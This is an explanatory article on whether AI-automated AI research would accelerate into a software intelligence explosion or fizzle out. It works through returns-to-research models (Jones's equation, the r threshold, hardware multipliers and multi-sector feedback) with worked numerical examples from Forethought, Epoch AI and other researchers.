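# Returns to algorithmic progress and whether AI-accelerated research runs away or fizzles out

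## The feedback loop and the question of returns

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the research on building better AI systems. This creates a feedback loop in which improvements in AI increase the amount of research AI can do, and that research leads to further improvements. The outcome depends on the returns to research, meaning how much improvement a given amount of research produces as the field advances. If returns are high, each improvement arrives sooner than the one before and progress runs away. If they are low, each improvement takes longer and progress fizzles out, even if AI does all the research. The idea dates from the 1960s, but serious attempts to measure the returns began only a few years ago.

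### Where AI progress comes from

Developers can build a better AI system with more processing power, better algorithms, or more and better data. Processing power, or compute, is the stock of computing hardware, which a company can increase by spending more money or buying better chips. More compute alone can improve a system a lot. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give the example of GPT-3. This language model was basically a larger GPT-2, but it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. The report groups nearly everything except hardware under "software": the design of the neural network, the training procedure, ways of obtaining good data, and the "scaffolding" of programs that lets a model use tools.

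Algorithmic efficiency (A) measures software progress by how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose that training a model to a certain test score took 1,000 units of compute in one year and 250 units three years later. The compute needed has halved twice, so A has doubled twice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2's accuracy in predicting text as the fixed level. Algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to reach it by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is between nine and ten doublings of A in seven years, or one about every nine months.

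A measure of this kind misses some important changes. Training on human ratings turned systems that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, and a ratio of costs doesn't express that change well. Forethought's convention for such cases is to count a new capability as one doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's total intellectual output as a doubling of efficiency would.

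Effective compute is processing power (K) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A). A company that triples its hardware while its algorithms double in efficiency has six times the effective compute, so its training runs achieve what would have taken six times the hardware with the old algorithms. Better algorithms could also deliver the whole sixfold gain without new chips, and a runaway on fixed hardware would depend on gains of this kind.

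### What the hardware is for

AI companies use their compute in three ways. They train new models, and they run experiments, often on small models, to test research ideas before committing a large training run to them. They also run finished models (inference) as researchers that read papers, write code and plan experiments.

The division matters because a gain in one use may not carry over to another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the size of an automated research workforce depends on inference compute, so the relevant gains are those that reduce the compute needed to run a trained model. Most measurements, including the 700-fold figure, are of training efficiency. In image recognition, at least, training and inference efficiency improved at about the same rate. OpenAI found that the compute needed to run the best algorithms at constant accuracy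 fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, and the compute needed to train them fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Both figures work out to a doubling of efficiency every 15 or 16 months.

Training a frontier model also takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the hardware used to train such a model could then probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that this number would reach many millions within a few years. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ.

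The size of the AI workforce depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs. The first systems to match human experts may need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, and the workforce would become enormous only as efficiency improved.

### Going round the loop

A company with a fixed stock of hardware might run 1,000 AI researchers on it. If they find an algorithm that halves the compute each of them needs, the same hardware can run 2,000, all looking for the next improvement. A gain in efficiency thus acts like population growth among researchers. The company could instead use the gain to make each researcher more capable, which widens the range of research tasks that AI can do.

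Older technologies have feedback loops too. Better chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. According to Chan and colleagues, AI differs in how much of the work it does. Design software helps an engineer, whereas AI systems replace people on a growing share of research tasks, so each advance speeds up more of the process. The AI software loop is also fast, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

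Economists measure the strength of each link in such a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that a one per cent change in another causes. If one per cent more researchers raises the pace of discovery by half a per cent, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the number of researchers makes discovery only about 1.4 times as fast. Elasticities along a chain multiply. If one per cent more efficiency lets the hardware run one per cent more AI researchers, an elasticity of 1, then the elasticity from efficiency back to discovery is 1 times 0.5, or 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues build their models of AI progress from such products. Whether 0.5 is enough for an explosion depends on how much harder the next discovery has become in the meantime, a factor that the earliest argument for an explosion left out.

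### Good's argument

The argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and there would, Good wrote, "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good implied but did not state that the process would repeat, with each machine building a better one.

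The premises establish that the machine can make *some* improvement, but not how large it is or how long the next one takes. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed an assumption that could fill this gap, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems (recorded in Cunningham's 2026 survey, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

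Experience in other fields gives reason for doubt. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken substantially more research labour as the easier discoveries ran out. In the earlier example, the company's first algorithm doubled its AI workforce from 1,000 to 2,000. If the next halving of compute takes twice as much work as the first, the larger workforce finishes it in the same time (economists write this break-even case as r = 1). If it takes three times as much work, the larger workforce needs 50% longer, so progress slows even though the AI systems are still improving.

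Crowding also slows research. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that models will become central to AI development but the gains won't compound, because the more agents a company sets on a problem, the more of their work is duplicated. He borrows Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", which holds that progress towards understanding intelligence makes further progress harder.

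A strong enough feedback loop would overcome both harder problems and duplicated work, so these objections do not refute Good. But they make an intelligence explosion depend on how strong the loop is, whereas Good considered it certain.

### Flatline or "foom"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the effect of this feedback would almost certainly be extreme. His essay *Hard Takeoff* (2008) uses bonds to show how feedback changes growth. An investor who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, so total receipts grow linearly, as y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, dy/dt = my and growth is exponential, as y = e^(mt). Human brains had stayed roughly constant while they improved technology, but an AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be reinvesting in the thing that does the improving.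 Yudkowsky argued that this process should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", a word that imitates the sound of an explosion and has stuck as the name for a runaway. Anything in between would need an "exactly right law of diminishing returns", a narrow condition the essay calls the soft takeoff keyhole.

One commenter objected that m in the equation can take any value, so speeds vary smoothly and no boundary separates fast from slow. Another argued that Yudkowsky could hardly rule out a gentle takeoff when he had denied in the essay that mathematics could predict a takeoff's course. Yudkowsky answered that these are different tasks, since an astronomer who doesn't know where an asteroid will go can still estimate how small a region of space it must cross to hit the Earth.

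If returns are a fixed number that could lie anywhere in a wide range, they are very unlikely to fall exactly at break-even. But returns slightly above break-even give an acceleration that may take years to show, and returns slightly below give a long, mild slowdown. To people living through it, neither would look much like an explosion or a flatline. Returns may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to change as bottlenecks appear, so a period of self-sustaining acceleration may be short-lived. Forethought suggests that governments could even keep progress near the middle on purpose, by putting up barriers when it seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as they imposed and lifted restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

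Yudkowsky's later treatment, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), is more open. It renames the issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The key number in a reactor is k, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. The paper lays out an argument for each of three possibilities.

- With k below one there is an "intelligence fizzle". Many computing problems demand exponentially more work for each further step in performance, so work w yields a gain of only log(w). Reinvesting that gain yields log(w + log(w)), and so on. Starting from 1,000 units of work, with natural logarithms, the sequence runs 6.908, 6.915, 6.915: the first reinvestment adds almost nothing and the second adds less still.
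- With k slightly above one there is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy, full of clever people who reinvest what they gain, has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and swapping carbon for silicon need not change that.
- With k well above one there is an explosion. Human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce large gains in intelligence, and people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, as an AI could.

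The Chicago reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes. Fermi understood the physics well enough to bring the reactor into the sort of narrow range that the 2008 essay called a keyhole, by easing out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time. Yudkowsky warns that nobody understands the improvement of minds that well.

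Good's story also begins abruptly, with people doing all the research until an ultraintelligent machine takes over. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence when GPT-4 was current, found this too all-or-nothing. Researchers were already handing small jobs to language models. Each generation of models would take on more jobs and speed up work on the next, and much of the acceleration could arrive before any single system was better than people at everything. On this view, the loop starts weak and strengthens as AI takes over more of the work, so low returns early on are not enough to predict what happens under full automation.

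### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Writers use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for different things. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorts the definitions by how strict they are. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any feedback from AI into its own improvement. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reserve it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Lambert requires growth faster than exponential. Clark has elsewhere allowed both a "maximalist" version, in which an AI autonomously builds its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies merely become more productive at a compounding rate.

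The same facts can meet one of these definitions and not another. A company whose models write most of its code has recursive self-improvement in Karpathy's sense but not in Anthropic's. Full automation could arrive and progress still fizzle out, which would meet Anthropic's definition but not Lambert's. Some of the disagreement about present-day AI comes from these differences in definition. *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how some observers see human researchers' use of AI tools as the early stages of Good's loop, while others see the same use as something much more ordinary.

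Here the term means that AI contributes to the development of better AI, whether people still do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether progress takes off or dies away. Toby Ord uses it in this broad sense in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A software intelligence explosion is the stronger case of self-sustaining acceleration with hardware and human labour held fixed. In a fizzle, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last even though AI does the research.

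As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and those companies are trying to automate the rest of their research. The size of the returns to algorithmic progress now partly determines how much warning governments and the public would get before a rapid acceleration.

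## How diminishing returns set a threshold between acceleration and slowdown

On fixed hardware, progress speeds up if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the last one, and slows down if it takes more. Economists had a model of research that could express this rule long before anyone applied it to AI.

### A field where all progress comes from papers

Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), imagine a field where AI systems do all the research and all progress comes from the papers they write. Each system always writes one paper a month. The papers only reduce the computing power each system needs, so more systems fit on the same hardware. At the start, the hardware can run one system, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers.

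In the fizzle, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The single system writes the first two papers in two months. The hardware can then run two systems, but the second doubling takes six papers, which they need three months to write. The third takes 18 papers, which four systems need 4.5 months to write. Each doubling takes longer because the number of papers needed triples while the number of systems only doubles.

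In the explosion, ideas still get harder to find, but each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Two systems write the next three papers in 1.5 months, and four systems write the next 4.5 papers in 1.125 months, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The total time for any number of doublings, 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 and so on, stays below 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months. Efficiency therefore passes every finite level within eight months.

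In the case between these two, the number of papers exactly doubles each time, so every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

| | AI systems at work | Fizzle | Break-even | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second doubling | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third doubling | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.125 months |
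| Fourth doubling | 8 | 54 papers, 6.75 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.75 papers, 0.84 months |
| Time for ten doublings | | 227 months | 20 months | 7.5 months |

The three fields look the same through the first doubling. But ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, take almost 19 years in the fizzle and less than eight months in the explosion.

The returns to software research (r) measure how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work ever done in the field, doubles. The measure uses cumulative effort because a company that doubles its staff overnight doesn't immediately double the quality of its technology. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the total ever written soon triples with each doubling too. A tripling is 1.58 doublings, so r is 1/1.58, or 0.63. In the explosion case r is 1.71, and at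 break-even it is exactly 1.

### Jones's law

The toy model leaves out crowding, which is when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The standard model includes both crowding and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

It comes from the economist Charles Jones, who was trying to explain the growth of whole economies. Earlier models implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, but over the 20th century the number of researchers rose enormously while growth rates stayed roughly constant. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, changed the models so that long-run growth depended on how fast the population was growing instead of on how large it was. Applied to AI, the central equation is

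dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency (A) is rising. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding among researchers. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6. Economists call this shortfall the "stepping on toes" effect.

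The exponent β (beta) covers the growing difficulty of finding ideas, or "fishing out". Its role is easier to see in the form that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use in *Estimating Idea Production*, with both sides divided by A:

(1/A) dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(−β)

The left side is now a percentage growth rate. If β were zero, the same team would improve efficiency by the same percentage every month. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the team's monthly percentage gain. If β is 0.25, each doubling reduces it by about 16%.

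With a constant number of human researchers, any β above zero makes growth slow down. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies find this pattern in software and AI algorithms as well as in older industries. Steady growth then requires a growing workforce. If labour grows at a constant percentage rate, the extra labour raises the growth rate of efficiency (A) in proportion to λ, while the harder problems lower it in proportion to β. The two effects cancel when λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as labour.

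That ratio is r. If r is 0.5 and the workforce doubles every two years, efficiency doubles every four years. With steady growth, cumulative effort also doubles every two years, so the ratio matches the definition based on cumulative effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the history of human research, before AI does any of the work, although the estimates are still rough.

### AI researchers in place of people

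If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the processing power available to run it multiplied by the efficiency with which it runs, or L = KA. Putting KA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ (KA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ K^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made the same substitution in 1985, for AI that speeds up the development of computer chips.

If processing power stays fixed, δK^λ is a constant, c, and the model reduces to dA/dt = c A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β. Higher efficiency supplies more research labour, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also means more of the easy ideas have been used up, which subtracts β.

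Ord's Forethought paper uses r for this exponent. Here, p always means the exponent and r always means λ/β, to avoid confusing the two. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but when λ is 1, they are equal only if β is also 1. With λ = 1 and β = 1/3, for example, r is 3 but p is only 1.67.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition by adding up feedback loops. The level of efficiency affects the pace of discovery directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and through the AI workforce, with an elasticity of λ. Acceleration sustains itself when the two elasticities add up to more than 1. In this model, the loop in the earlier example, with an elasticity of 0.5, is enough for an explosion if β is below 0.5.

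### Three kinds of growth

Dividing dA/dt = c A^p by A gives the percentage growth rate, c A^(λ−β). The later path of A depends on whether this rate rises or falls as A increases. The formulas below start from A = 1, so c is the initial growth rate.

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and the growth rate rises with A. The solution is

A = 1/(1 − (λ−β)ct)^(1/(λ−β))

The expression in the large bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/((λ−β)c), and A tends to infinity as t approaches that date. This is called hyperbolic growth. If efficiency starts out growing at 10% a month and λ exceeds β by 0.5, efficiency reaches four times its starting level after 10 months and 100 times after 18, and the formula goes to infinity at 20 months.

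If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays at c and A = e^(ct). With the same initial growth rate of 10% a month, efficiency reaches 7.4 times its original level after 20 months. Cunningham and colleagues call this case a "knife-edge" because even a slight change in either exponent would make growth speed up or slow down.

If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and the solution is

A = (1 + (β−λ)ct)^(1/(β−λ))

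Efficiency now grows as a power of time. With the same starting rate of 10% a month and β larger than λ by 0.5, it grows roughly as the square of time. After 20 months, efficiency has reached four times its starting level and its growth rate has dropped to 5% a month.

During this slowdown, the growth rate keeps falling towards zero, but efficiency still eventually passes any given level. In the example, the absolute gain gets larger every month while the percentage gain shrinks. Progress would level off completely only if something outside the equation stopped it, such as a limit on how good algorithms can be.

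When the exponent p is 0.999, just below the threshold, A grows as the thousandth power of time, according to a table in Ord's Forethought paper. This is technically a fizzle, but the growth would look exponential until efficiency had risen many thousandfold.

In the explosive case, A becomes infinite at a finite date, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this of a real quantity. Exponential growth often describes the beginning of a process well and then fails as the process runs into a limit, and hyperbolic growth could do the same. A hyperbolic model would still be useful if it held while efficiency rose by a factor of thousands or millions. On this reading, some force missing from the model must have taken over by the date at which A becomes infinite.

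### Direction and pace

When A doubles, the growth rate c A^(λ−β) changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) derives this result. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1, by an amount that depends on the gap between λ and β.

Two fields with the same r can thus speed up or slow down at different rates. Suppose that r is 2 in both and the first doubling takes a month. In the first field, λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and all the doublings together fit into 3.4 months. In the second, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, so each doubling takes 84% as long as the last, and together they fit into 6.3 months. For a given r, more crowding makes both an explosion and a fizzle more gradual.

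Eth and Davidson work through two cases without crowding (λ = 1), in both of which the first doubling of efficiency takes one month. In the first case, r is 0.7. Each doubling of efficiency takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 doublings of cumulative work, so each step needs 2^1.43 = 2.69 times as much work as the one before. With twice as many AI researchers, the step takes 2.69/2 = 1.35 times as long. The formula gives the same answer, since β is 1.43 and 2^0.43 is 1.35. The first doubling takes 30 days, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days.

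In the second case, r is 3. Each doubling needs 1.26 times as much work as the one before, but the workforce is twice as large, so it finishes in 0.63 times as long. The first doubling takes a month, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. All five take about 74 days, and the formula reaches infinity at 82 days.

Even when r is 0.7 and progress fizzles out, the first five doublings take about ten months and amount to a 32-fold improvement. Eth and Davidson roughly estimated in 2025 that the capacity of leading AI systems was growing about 64-fold a year from better software, better chips and more spending combined. Software alone would come fairly close to that rate in the first year of the fizzle, which starts from AI that can already do all the research.

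Most of this burst comes from automation itself. The initial doubling time of one month is an illustrative figure for how fast software might improve once AI takes over the research, compared with about three months before. Automation makes progress jump to a higher speed, and r determines how that speed changes afterwards. When r is 0.7, the gain wears off quickly, and the fifth doubling takes 100 days, longer than a doubling took before automation. An r just below 1 would preserve most of the gain for much longer. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

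In this model, a low r rules out runaway growth, but AI could still change very fast for a year. For someone worried about that first year, the size of the initial jump may matter as much as r.

### The effect of more hardware

Fixed processing power appears in the equation only as part of the constant c, so it multiplies the speed of progress but doesn't affect the exponent. A company with ten times the hardware goes through the same history ten times as fast if λ is 1, and about four times as fast if λ is 0.6.

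If r is 3, ten times the hardware brings the infinity forward from 82 days to about eight. If r is 0.7, it brings the 32-fold improvement forward from ten months to one, but each doubling still takes 1.35 times as long as the last. More chips can therefore make progress much faster, but they cannot stop it from slowing down when r is 0.7.

The same holds for anything else that changes only the starting speed, such as more productive AI researchers. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research group Epoch AI, likewise treats the constant as having only a quantitative effect, while r can change the kind of growth. Hardware that keeps growing during the process is different because its growth separately speeds up progress.

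### What the threshold takes for granted

The condition that r must exceed 1 depends on several assumptions, and most disagreement about a software intelligence explosion is about those assumptions rather than the algebra.

The equation L = KA has no term for human researchers, so it applies only once AI can do every part of the research. As long as some tasks still need humans, doubling efficiency does not double the useful workforce, so the feedback is weaker than the equation implies.

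The model also treats research as pure thinking and leaves out experiments, which use computing power that better algorithms may not free up. Epoch AI warns that the simple model will overstate the case for an explosion if experiments matter a lot. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by attributing only part of progress to AI labour. If that share is α (alpha), the strength of the feedback falls from λ to λα, and r becomes λα/β. Their middle values for λ, α and β are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25, so including experiments halves r from 2.4 to 1.2. That is still above the threshold, but each doubling would take 97% as long as the last. Software would have to improve about a millionfold before progress was twice as fast as at the start.

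In this equation, every gain in efficiency also feeds back into research immediately. In practice, AI companies need time to train and deploy a new model, and Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity by a fixed date if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time.

Another simplification is that A measures AI's efficiency, so an increase in A means more researchers of the same ability. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and not strictly an intelligence explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more productive. This simplification biases the model in the opposite direction from the others, but the size of the effect can't be estimated from the model.

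Finally, the exponents stay the same however far A rises. Eth and Davidson give several reasons for expecting each doubling of effort to yield a roughly constant number of doublings in efficiency. Researchers find the easier ideas first, so progress takes more and more work, but a typical idea improves efficiency by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Other technologies have followed similar curves for decades. The costs of transistors and solar panels, for instance, fell by a fairly steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production.

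Those savings came from production rather than research, though, and partly from practice in the factory. Eth and Davidson accept that the pattern could be an artefact and that another relationship might fit better, in which case their analysis could be badly wrong. If the exponents change over time, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, the condition describes only the present.

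## What changes when processing power also grows

The threshold at r = 1 applies to a fixed stock of hardware, but the real stock is growing. The total computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If hardware keeps growing and returns are below the threshold, efficiency growth settles at a steady rate instead of fading away. That rate can be several times the growth rate of the hardware.

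In the Forethought paper, Ord holds hardware fixed because he assumes it grows much more slowly than efficiency during an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also holds it fixed, on the grounds that hardware is unlikely to join the feedback loop over such short periods. This simplification is reasonable when r is well above 1, but when r is below 1, software progress slows until hardware growth matters a great deal.

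### The multiplier

When AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is K times A, so its growth rate is the sum of the two growth rates, g_K + g_A. As with human researchers, efficiency in the long run grows r times as fast as research labour. Therefore

g_A = r (g_K + g_A)

and solving for g_A gives

g_A = g_K r/(1 − r)

Effective compute grows at g_K + g_A, which comes to

g_K/(1 − r)

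The factor 1/(1 − r) is a multiplier like the one economists use for government spending. One per cent more hardware runs one per cent more AI researchers, who eventually raise efficiency by r per cent. That gain makes it possible to run another r per cent more researchers, who raise efficiency by a further r² per cent, and so on. The total increase in AI researchers is 1 + r + r² + ... per cent, which equals 1/(1 − r) per cent as long as r is below 1.

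If r is 0.5, efficiency grows as fast as hardware, and effective compute grows twice as fast as hardware. If r is 0.8, efficiency grows four times as fast as hardware, and effective compute five times as fast. With hardware that doubles every year, effective compute would double every six months in the first case and about every ten weeks in the second. Because growth compounds, effective compute after one year would be 4 times its starting level in the first case and 32 times in the second.

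| r | Growth rate of efficiency, relative to hardware | Growth rate of effective compute, relative to hardware | Rise in effective compute while hardware triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 4.8-fold |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 9-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 39-fold |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5 | 243-fold |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 59,000-fold |

The bottom row is hard to treat as a forecast because the multiplier depends heavily on the exact value of r near the threshold. No current estimate of r is precise enough to distinguish 0.8 from 0.9.

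Research done only by people has no such multiplier. If the human workforce grows at rate n, efficiency grows at r times n, because better algorithms don't produce more people. Replacing the human workforce with AI running on equally fast-growing hardware therefore multiplies the long-run growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − r). If r is 0.5, a human workforce that triples every year raises efficiency 1.7-fold a year, while AI researchers on hardware that triples every year raise it threefold.

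Human research at AI companies has been growing almost that fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. But no company can triple its staff every year for long, so the human-only growth rate would eventually fall even without automation.

At r = 1 the series becomes 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which has no finite sum. On fixed hardware, r = 1 was the break-even case, with steady exponential growth. When hardware also grows, the growth rate keeps rising even though r is not above 1.

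### How long the boost takes to arrive

The multiplier describes where growth ends up, and the approach can take years. In the standard model, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to K^λ A^(λ−β). Its own percentage rate of change is therefore

(1/g_A) dg_A/dt = λ g_K − (β − λ) g_A

Hardware growth raises the rate of algorithmic progress. Ideas also become harder to find, which lowers the rate by more than the larger AI workforce raises it. These effects balance at the steady rate, g_K r/(1 − r).

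The gap between efficiency's current doubling time and its final value shrinks at the rate λ g_K. If λ is 1, the gap halves each time the hardware doubles. If λ is 0.6, halving the gap takes 1.67 times as long as doubling the hardware.

Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose that this continues, that r is 0.8 and λ is 0.6, and that efficiency is doubling every nine months when AI takes over the research. The doubling time for efficiency then falls toward 7/4 = 1.75 months, reaching 5.3 months after one year, 3.5 after two and 2.6 after three. Much of the fivefold boost would therefore arrive only after several more doublings of hardware.

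Growth can also start above the steady rate and slow to it. In Eth and Davidson's fizzle, with r at 0.7, λ at 1 and a first doubling of one month, the software doubling time grew without limit when hardware was fixed. If hardware doubles every seven months, the software doubling time rises to two months after seven months and 2.5 months after fourteen, then levels off at three months. That is about the doubling time they assumed for software before automation, so in this example automation gives a burst of fast progress and then growth returns to roughly its old pace.

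All these figures depend on the model's assumptions. They also assume that companies devote a constant share of their hardware to AI researchers. Nobody has yet seen fully automated research settle at a steady rate.

The model also implies that this kind of boost lasts only as long as hardware keeps growing. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes software progress below the threshold as "reliant on the growth of physical FLOP", meaning the number of calculations the hardware can do. If hardware growth halves, the steady growth of efficiency also halves, and if hardware growth stops, progress fizzles out again.

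### When AI improves the chips

AI can also affect how fast hardware grows. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which several research sectors feed one another. For example, better software helps chip research, and better chips help software research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which can happen even when no sector could grow explosively alone.

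An economy with only two technologies, software and chips, is enough to see how this works. Let A be the efficiency of the software and H the performance of each chip, and keep the number of chips constant. The AI workforce is then proportional to H times A. A fixed share of it works on software and the rest on chips. Let λ be 1 and β be 5/3 in both sectors, so that r is 0.6 in each. These are made-up values, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The equations are

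dA/dt = a (HA) A^(−2/3) = a H A^(1/3)

dH/dt = b (HA) H^(−2/3) = b A H^(1/3)

where a and b are constants.

If chips never improve, one per cent more software efficiency raises the pace of software progress by only a third of a per cent. Software progress then fizzles out, with each doubling of efficiency taking 1.59 times as long as the last. Chip progress would fizzle out in the same way if software never improved, but each technology also speeds up the other.

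| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress | +0.33% | +1% |
| Pace of chip progress | +1% | +0.33% |

When both technologies improve by 1%, the two rows add up to a 1.33% increase in the pace of progress. The pace rises by a larger percentage than the technologies do, so growth accelerates. If the first doubling of both takes a year, each later doubling takes 79% as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take less than five years.

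The number 1.33 is the table's dominant eigenvalue. The feedback drives the sectors towards improving in certain proportions, which are equal in this example. When they improve in those proportions, a one per cent improvement in all of them raises the pace in every sector by 1.33 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues restate Davidson and colleagues' general result as a rule that acceleration sustains itself if the dominant eigenvalue is above 1. The rule works for any number of sectors, and for a single sector it means that the exponent p must exceed 1.

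For two sectors that share one AI workforce, the condition is equivalent to the two values of r adding up to more than 1. In the example they add up to 1.2. If they add up to less than 1, there is no explosion. But if companies also buy more chips every year, effective compute grows 1/(1 − r_A − r_H) times as fast as the number of chips, where r_A and r_H are the returns in software and chip research. With r_A at 0.5 and no AI help for chip research, this multiplier is 2. Adding AI help for chip research, with r_H at 0.3, raises it to 5.

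Automating a small share of chip research can push combined returns above the threshold of 1, but only if software returns are already close to it. If AI labour counts for 5% of the chip research effort and people do the rest, r_H enters the sum at 5% of its value. With r at 0.9 for software and 3 for chips, the total is 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05, just above the threshold. If software returns were 0.5, the total would be only 0.65.

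### When AI pays for its own hardware

Davidson and colleagues include a second feedback loop, in which more capable AI raises economic output and higher output pays for more research. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of this loop, output pays for more chips for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers, and economic growth also generates more training data. Acceleration then requires the strengths of three channels to add up to more than 1: the software loop, purchases of training compute and data, and purchases of research compute. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fizzle out alone, but the total would reach 1.05 if purchases of training compute and data added 0.2 and purchases of research compute added 0.15.

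"Output" in this model can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the company version already applies, and the leading companies' finances support this view. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year.

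One company can sustain this loop much more easily than the world can. A company with more revenue can outbid other users for existing chips, and while it is small, its purchases hardly affect the price. But OpenAI and Anthropic are no longer small. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and considers them the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips in the first months of 2026. If their hardware quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's chip supply.

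### An explosion within six years?

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, to see how fast the combined loops might act. It assumes full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors. Growth in the simulation goes to infinity (a singularity) within six years, though as with the single-sector model, the infinity is not meant literally.

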